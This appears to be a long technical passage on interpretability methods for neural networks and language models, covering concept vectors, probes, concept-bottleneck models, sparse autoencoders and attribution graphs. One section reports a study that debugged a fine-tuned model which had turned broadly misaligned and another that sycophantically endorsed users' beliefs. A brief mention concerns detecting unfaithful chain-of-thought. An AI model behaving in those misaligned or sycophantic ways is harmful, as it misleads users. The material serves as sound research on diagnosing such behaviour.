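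Related concepts are also hard to score separately, because their vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for brown hair and black hair are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a network's gradient is (1, 0) on every image. The derivative is 1 for brown hair and 0.8 for black hair, so both have a TCAV score of 1, although the network responds only to the brown-hair direction. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on one concept against related ones, such as stripes against dots and mesh, instead of against random photos. This separates only the concepts an analyst thinks to compare.

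### Being present and being used

A linear classifier trained on hidden states is also called a probe. Its accuracy can show that a concept is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings and found properties that the model didn't use to make its predictions.

TCAV adds a derivative to a probe, which shows whether the output responds to a small change along the probe's direction. But the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing the output. Suppose that mentioning a woman raises h₁ by 10 and h₂ by 1, and the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" is 5h₂. The difference between sentences with and without a woman is (10, 1), or about (0.995, 0.1) as a unit vector. A unit step in that direction raises the logit difference by 0.5, while a unit step along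 h₂ raises it by 5. The TCAV score is still 1, because the derivative along the probe's direction is positive for every sentence.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, measured this gap in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks included gender, emotion, religion, grammatical number and indirect-object identification. For gender, they took contexts in which either "she" or "he" could follow and built directions in several ways. One method averages the difference between the hidden states at the two pronouns. Another averages the difference between the gradients of the model's loss for each pronoun, computed at the position before the pronoun.

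The gradient method is closely related to attribution patching. The loss for a word is −log p, and log p is the word's logit minus a term that is the same for every word. That term cancels in the difference between the two losses. The direction is therefore, apart from its sign, the average gradient of the difference between the two logits, which is the gradient Nanda used for John and Mary.

For detection, Drechsel and Herbold tested how well each direction separated the target concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, and used the worst result as the score. For intervention, they added or subtracted the direction and measured the change in the probability of the target word. They allowed only interventions that kept the model's general language score at 99% or more of its original value.

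Averaged activations were best at detection. Editing the model's weights using gradients with respect to those weights produced the strongest interventions. Gradients with respect to the hidden state were about twice as effective for intervention as averaged activations, but this advantage largely disappeared without choosing the best layer. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features without being given a concept, produced the weakest interventions on average.

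Part of the difference may come from the position where the features are chosen. The hidden states for "she" and "he" differ only after the pronoun has appeared, but an intervention has to act before it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose sparse features at the earlier position, the average effect rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

A more basic reason is that the gradient direction is computed from the same output it is later used to change. It points where the logit of "she" rises fastest relative to "he", and the test then measures the probability of such words. Success is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the concept "female" rather than just a tendency to write "she". Drechsel and Herbold measured the effect only at the target word, not in longer text, where the two would be easier to tell apart. Detecting whether a concept is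 present will need a different direction from changing the output, and a score computed along one direction doesn't apply to the other.

### LACOAT and clusters of hidden states

All these methods can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, proposed to group a model's hidden states first and let a reader recognise the concepts afterwards. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), was an early attempt to combine such groups with IG. (Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, did something similar for an image classifier, using cluster centres as concepts and IG to connect them across layers.)

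Yu and colleagues sort the hidden states of words in the training data into 400 or 600 clusters, depending on the task. The word "trump" can belong to different clusters as a verb, a family name or part of a tower's name. To explain a prediction, they score the tokens with IG and keep the highest-scoring ones that together make up half of the total score. A classifier then assigns each of these tokens' hidden states to a cluster, and ChatGPT uses the input and the cluster's members to describe what the members have in common. Because the hidden state includes context, it helps to select the right sense of the word.

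They tested the clusters in the last layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. For each input, they subtracted the top cluster's average hidden state from the state the model uses to choose a label. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the cluster's vector | Labels flipped | Labels flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
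| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The clusters clearly contain information that matters for sentiment and toxicity. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information relevant to inference is spread over several clusters.

But random vectors are a weak control. A hidden state usually lies near the average of its own cluster, so subtracting that average may leave very little. The model might then give the same label to almost every input. If the two labels are about equally common, its accuracy would be near 50%, close to the results for sentiment and toxicity. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters consisted almost entirely of examples with one label. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would show whether the particular concept matters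 or only its members' shared label.

The experiment also provides little evidence about IG. At the last layer, the model predicts the label from the state of one special token, so no other token's state can affect the prediction and IG has only one token to select. Any contribution from IG would have to appear in earlier layers, where the clusters match the prediction less well.

Assigning states to clusters also gets harder in late layers. In BERT, the classifier's accuracy was 100% at layer 2, but at layer 12 it was 84% in part-of-speech tagging and 68% in the sentiment task. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to hidden states crowding together in late layers, and the right cluster was among the classifier's top five at least 94% of the time. Yet they recommend explanations from the last layer as the most informative, even though nearly a third of the sentiment states are assigned to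 the wrong cluster there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy fell from 98% at the start to 49% at layer 8 and was 66% at the end.

Four people judged the explanations of 50 predictions. They found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. They found ChatGPT's descriptions helpful in only 17 cases, neutral in 29 and a hindrance in 4. When the model's prediction was wrong, the description helped in only 1 of 22 cases. In most of those 22 cases, ChatGPT reported no relation between the input and the cluster, which might at least serve as a warning. When Yu and colleagues gave it the predicted label, its explanation connected the input to that label whether or not the label was correct.

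### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues think the problem is that models are explained only after training. Ordinary training rewards good predictions, but it doesn't require hidden states to split into meaningful parts or gradients to be accurate for large changes. They accept that a method applied after training can succeed, but argue that nothing guarantees it will. They also point out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside and give contradictory attributions for the same input, so even a correct explanation may apply to only one training run.

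A gradient score can be accurate without a guarantee. An analyst can check it by patching, and in many of the tests described earlier the scores were accurate enough to be useful. The argument is stronger for meaning, which patching alone can't establish.

Madsen and colleagues divide the requirements for an attribution into two groups. For causal faithfulness, the scored variable must be part of the computation, its score must predict how the output changes when somebody changes the variable, and that kind of change must have occurred in the model's training. For semantic faithfulness, the description must accurately state what the variable encodes, the described variables together must account for enough of the prediction, and the rest must be reported. The "sports" variable that also encodes gender can meet the causal requirements but not the semantic ones.

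Drechsel and Herbold's interventions tested causal faithfulness, while the ratings of LACOAT's clusters tested whether people can understand a description. A reader could find a cluster clear even if it had no effect on the prediction.

### How Steerling-8B uses labelled concepts

To meet both sets of requirements, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict concepts as well as words. It is a diffusion model that starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and fills them in any order before moving to the next block.

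The list of concepts had to exist before training. A language model wrote about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct, for 44 million short chunks of text. The researchers grouped the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. People can't supply the concepts at this scale, so they checked a sample instead.

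In one check, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in text with a given concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and judged 17% of the lists incoherent. In another check, eight people rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The automatic names were therefore rated at least as highly as human ones, but some of the word lists had no clear concept to name.

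The model's concept module sits after the last transformer layer. It splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + û + ε

Each labelled concept i has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The term û is a similar sum over about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. At each position, the module uses only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones. Because the final step is linear, the score of concept i for a token y is simply

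kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y)

This is exactly how much the logit would fall if one removed the concept's term and left the rest of the sum unchanged. Because the logit is linear in that term, none of the errors of attribution patching arise.

Training ties each activation to its label. The labels apply to chunks, so the training objective uses the probability that a concept is active at one or more tokens in a chunk, which is 1 minus the product of the (1 − kᵢ) values. If "tennis" has an activation of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Other objectives train the unlabelled part to represent what the labelled part leaves out, without duplicating the labelled part. For much of training, the researchers also used the correct labels in the sum instead of the model's predictions, which makes it harder for unrelated information to leak into an activation. They dropped ε at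 random so that the model would depend on it less.

### What stays outside the labelled concepts

The sum is exact however poorly the concepts describe h, because ε makes up any difference. Suppose h is (2, 3) and W_y is (1, 1), so the logit is 5. "Sports" has an activation of 0.5 and the vector (2, 0), so it adds 1 to the logit. The unlabelled concepts sum to (1, 2) and add 3. The remainder, ε, is (0, 1) and adds the last 1.

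If we replace the sports vector with an arbitrary one, (−3, 7), the new vector adds 2, ε becomes (2.5, −2.5) and adds 0, and the total is still 5. The scores add up whatever the vectors mean. Unless someone edits a concept, the three parts always sum to h, so removing the whole module from the finished model would not change its output. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would leave the scores exact but practically uninformative, so they trained the model to keep the remainder small.

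They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of Steerling-8B's logits, or 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures count labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so 87.6% is only an upper limit on the labelled concepts' share. In the toy example with the original sports vector, the same measure is 80%, although "sports" provides only 20%. In Steerling-8B, more than a tenth of the prediction comes from outside all concepts, and an unknown further part comes from concepts that had no name when training began.

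A critic would ask for the labelled concepts' share on its own, and for the model's performance with both the unlabelled concepts and ε removed. Trials with a smaller model give a hint about the answer. Removing only ε raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but hurt performance enough that Madsen and colleagues kept ε.

Leakage is also hard to rule out. Their measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. It compares the two parts as wholes, so it couldn't detect gender information inside the activation for "sports". Training a probe to predict gender from that activation alone would test this directly.

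### Costs and steering

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, though it would make up 89% of a 10-million-parameter model. The base model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on a set of six benchmarks, while Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4. The comparison models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and different data, so the gap can't all be due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module and found that the loss in performance didn't grow with scale. The cleanest test would compare Steerling-8B with a model that is identical except for the module.

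Steering gives a more direct test of the labels, since adding the vector for a concept should produce text about it. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. At the end of the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the text. Naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. Steering worked especially poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly one third never became active at any strength.

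They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the two scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score was 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before this training. Steering also adds the vector at several earlier layers, so its effects pass through the rest of the network and the exact formula for the final step doesn't predict them.

Subtracting a concept also had side effects. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The vector had been lowering the logits of those words, which its label gives no reason to expect. The researchers avoided these side effects by changing only the logits that the concept raises.

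Steerling-8B also scores input words, using IG with the mask token as the baseline. That token appears constantly in training, so it represents a missing word better than a vector of zeros does. But Sanyal and Ren's objection still applies, because the straight path from the mask token to the word passes through points that never occur in training.

Even a perfect set of concept scores would explain only the last step, from the final hidden state to the logits. If "sports" is active in a text about a job applicant, its score measures its effect on the next word but doesn't show why it is active. That depends on the hidden states of earlier layers, which have no labelled concepts in Steerling-8B either.

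## Can features learned from activations supply the concepts?

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the hidden states of any layer in a trained model, without labels or a list of concepts. An SAE represents each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a sparse feature, which researchers hope stands for a single concept, but someone still has to identify that concept.

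### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

An SAE writes a hidden state h as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and its activation zᵢ is zero or positive. The vector b is the same for every state, and ε is the error, the part of h that the other terms fail to reproduce. The SAE's encoder computes zᵢ much as a neuron would, by taking the dot product of h with learned weights, adding a constant and applying ReLU or a similar function. Training minimises

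‖ε‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest activations. The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Marks and colleagues, for example, used 64 features per dimension.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition. In the pentagon example, a toy network stored feature 2 as the state (0.31, 0.95), so the feature's score was split between two coordinates as 0.10 and 0.90. An SAE that had learned the pentagon's five directions could represent the same state as one unit of feature 2, which would then receive the whole score of 1.

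### Projecting the gradient onto one feature

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to zᵢ is the dot product of dᵢ with the gradient for the hidden state, so one backward pass gives the derivative for every feature in the dictionary. Multiplying the derivative with respect to zᵢ by the change in zᵢ gives the feature's attribution patching score.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a study from OpenAI, use a variant that skips the encoder. Let a be the hidden state at one token of a prompt, ā the average hidden state over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. L is the loss on a completion, which is high when the model gives the completion a low probability, and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. The score follows in two steps:

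1. The state contains an amount a · d of the feature's direction. Replacing this with the average amount, ā · d, and leaving everything at right angles to d unchanged gives the new state a − ((a − ā) · d)d.
2. To first order, the loss changes by the dot product of g with the change in the state. This is −(g · d)((a − ā) · d), and it is the feature's score.

Suppose the state has 2 units more of the feature than average, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit added. The score is −(−0.5)(2) = 1, so removing the excess should raise the loss by about 1. If the loss is minus the log-probability, this would cut the completion's probability to roughly 37% of its original value. Like any estimate from a single gradient, the score can be far off when the output doesn't change linearly with the feature.

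Skipping the encoder can give inactive features large scores, as the pentagon example shows. If the loss falls by 1 per unit of feature 2 and the average state is zero, the formula gives feature 2 a score of 1, but it also gives 0.65 to each of features 4 and 5, although neither is active. Their directions point largely away from feature 2's, so the state has a large negative component along each. Projecting out either direction would therefore remove part of feature 2. Multiplying by the encoder's activations instead would give both features a score of zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between directions are usually much smaller.

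To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They compute a feature's score for each and subtract the second from the first. The prompt's hidden states are the same in both cases, so only the gradient differs. They then average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions. The result estimates how much the feature pushed the model toward the completion that shows the behaviour, just as Nanda's scores estimated what pushed a model toward "Mary" rather than "John".

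### Attribution against activation difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's first of two cases was a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

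They then steered with each selected feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see whether the bad behaviour declined and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether the bad behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. The second case used the same design, with 148 pairs of completions, to study a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

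In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by comparing activations could steer the models, both towards the bad behaviour and away from it, and their average effect was larger. Steering produces new completions, which makes it a better test than recomputing the loss on the old ones. Still, only attribution used information about which completions were bad, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing find its advantage unsurprising. Attribution also has the practical benefit of needing only one model, while comparing activations needs a second, closely related one.

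### One feature with two descriptions

The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Researchers usually label features, like neurons, from the passages that activate them most. For this feature, GPT-5 described those passages as long-form political argument on subjects such as policy, governance and ideological conflict. But when Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the feature, GPT-5 described the output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The tokens closest to the feature's direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

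An auditor who had only the first description might have dismissed the feature, since political argument has no obvious connection with bad health advice or flattering a user. The score correctly identified a direction that changes the behaviour, but the label from the top examples gave little idea of how it does so. The label describes the ordinary web text in which the feature is most active, while the score depends on how the feature affects the output on a particular set of prompts.

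Both descriptions could be partly right, because heated political commentary is common on the web. One could test which fits better by checking whether the feature is active on a furious restaurant review and inactive on a dry policy paper. More steering wouldn't resolve this, because the name "provocative" came partly from the steered text, and steering strongly along a direction may produce text that the feature's normal activity doesn't.

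In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues labeled features by looking at the passages that activate a feature, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it is connected to. The easiest features to label were those in early layers that respond to a specific word and those in late layers that promote one. Features in the middle layers were harder to label. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

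Even so, the researchers made many mistakes in a setting where they could check the answers. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They had thought this feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the examples of ordinary text where it was active. They discovered the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of cases for a concept like refusal.

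### Sparse feature circuits

A ranking of features in one layer doesn't show how they work together. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They treated every feature as a component of the model, along with each error term so that the model's behaviour stayed unchanged. They scored the components with IG-activations and the connections between them with a similar approximation. The components and connections that scored above a threshold form a sparse feature circuit.

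On subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues later found that part of this advantage came from the choice of neurons. Node counts also make the feature circuits look simpler than they are, because each error term counts as one node although it is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

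The researchers raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the resulting circuit had 86 nodes, and they could interpret them. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that modifies the subject, and others promote the matching verb form. But this circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

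A second experiment tested whether people's labels for features are good enough to act on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set with men and women in both jobs, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the job, and switched those off. The classifier's answers then matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0% of the time, which is close to chance.

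They then used labelled data from the balanced set to choose the 55 features that mattered most for gender. Removing those worked no better than removing the features chosen by human judgement, so the human judgements were very accurate here. They abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. However, gender is easy to recognise in a biography, and a bias towards a less familiar concept would be a harder test of the feature labels.

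### Attribution graphs

SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. They proposed imitating the block instead with a transcoder, which uses a large set of sparse features to predict the block's output from its input.

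Ameisen and colleagues built on this with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same top token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they fix the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's. The replacement then produces exactly the original output on that prompt.

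After these adjustments, every direct connection between two features is linear. The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ, with all the frozen terms treated as constants. This is input-times-gradient again, but here it is exact. If a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from an error node, its total input is 4. The graph of all these edges is an attribution graph.

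A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. On one acronym prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the prompt.

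Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin", and a shortcut that bypasses "Texas". When the model was asked for a rhyme to "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the next line. The researchers found planning features like these in about half of the poems they examined.

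### Checks in the original model

An edge is exact only for the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In the poem, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding "green" changed the final word only when done at the line break.

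Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the predictions could have failed. The swap is especially good evidence, because the label "California" predicted a specific new answer. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the interventions hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, and effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. These examples are also successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

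Ameisen and colleagues also compared a feature's predicted influence on later features with the effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably more in later layers. A graph therefore predicts effects a few layers away much better than effects across the whole model.

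Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't explain it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding this information to the graphs.

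### Attribution graphs in 2026

Labelling one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five example passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and then to group the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group in Gemma-2-2B lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it.

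They also compared the automatic groups with human ones in 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of roughly human size and 67% for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method because that method formed its groups from the same kind of description. When the model instead had to pick out passages that activate a group's features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

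Patel and colleagues then labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text and had another model select the ten most interesting. They read these and found two convincing. In one, features for rivers were active when the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Longer samples continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that the model was already representing a river it had yet to mention.

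Other papers apply the method beyond ordinary text prediction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that process images and text, and human experts derive the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected steps of a model's written reasoning to find reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and checks the predicted influences by removing single features from the original model. It reports accuracy on 86 target features from its own case studies that is comparable to earlier results for language models.

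The most serious criticism from 2026 comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which argues that the cross-layer design can lead transcoders to turn a multi-step computation into a single step. A blog post on the same experiments describes a hand-built two-layer network that checks whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, so its graph had no intermediate step.

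The training objective encourages cross-layer transcoders to rely on early layers, because an early feature that is already active can contribute to later layers while adding little to the loss, and activating a new feature later adds more. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly everything to the first two layers, whereas transcoders trained for single layers spread the credit fairly evenly. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and partly valued it, because it shortens repetitive chains. On one prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The researchers acknowledged that this shortening could hide real steps.

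### Unexplained error, splitting and absorption

SAE training rewards reconstruction and sparsity. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a unit that the model uses, and the SAE always leaves part of the activation unexplained. That unexplained part made up 1% to 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' SAEs. In Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

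How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They argue that error nodes at least make the gap visible. An analyst can measure how much of the output passes through them and distrust the graph when the share is high.

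Features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew. This narrowing, called feature splitting, can hide a concept from an attribution ranking. Suppose the idea of saying "during" adds 3 to the logit on each of ten prompts, but through a different feature each time. Averaged over the prompts, each feature scores 0.3, and a threshold of 1 would exclude them all.

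In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature may come to represent "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". On a prompt about New York, that feature is inactive and scores zero, even if the model's output depends on New York being an American city. Grouping features into supernodes helps when a concept is split across several features, but the grouping is laborious and depends on correct labels. Researchers have also proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together.

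### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

An SAE that finds the model's own concepts should learn the same features each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

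In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across the runs. The average was about 75%, with many features in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the dictionary was smaller and the model was different.

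Removing a set of stable features, the ones that reappeared, damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number made up for the unstable features' lower activity. The descriptions mentioned word fragments for 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. If a concept occupies a plane, one SAE may describe the plane with two directions and another with the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. This is the problem of arbitrary axes on a smaller scale. An analyst could avoid it by scoring the whole plane instead of single features.

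The test for a match was fairly loose, however. Two directions counted as the same feature if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Suppose the gradient g and the state's difference from the average, a − ā, both lie along the first direction, d. Replacing d in the score −(g · d)((a − ā) · d) with a second direction at the 0.7 threshold multiplies each factor by 0.7, so the score falls by about half. A feature can therefore count as stable even though its attribution changes substantially from run to run.

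### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs do better than dictionaries that are partly random. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

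They then trained three restricted SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. Another had random, fixed encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. The third, which they call soft-frozen, started with random feature directions and could change them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

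The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict which passages activate it. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept, such as sentiment or profession, from one feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

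The soft-frozen SAE did best overall, but its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a learned part 0.6 times its length. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is large by comparison. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse on some tests, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. But they matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts in at least one setting, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

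Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A readable label and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seemed, because partly random dictionaries can produce both. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders or attribution scores. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their steering results with those of random features from a trained SAE, but not with those of the top-scoring features from a frozen one. Repeating their study with a frozen dictionary would show how much of the result comes from the learned features and how much from using the gradient to search a very large set of directions.

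## Do the scores let a person answer practical questions about a model?

People often compute attribution scores to help them make a decision. A bank may want to tell a rejected applicant whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. Someone working with a language model may want to know whether strengthening a hidden feature would make the model refuse more requests. Answering each of these questions requires knowing how the output would change if one number changed.

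### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that any method that is both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at such questions. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value from game theory.

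When scores satisfy completeness, a person can't tell from an input's score alone whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in each. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so raising x slightly raises f and lowers g.

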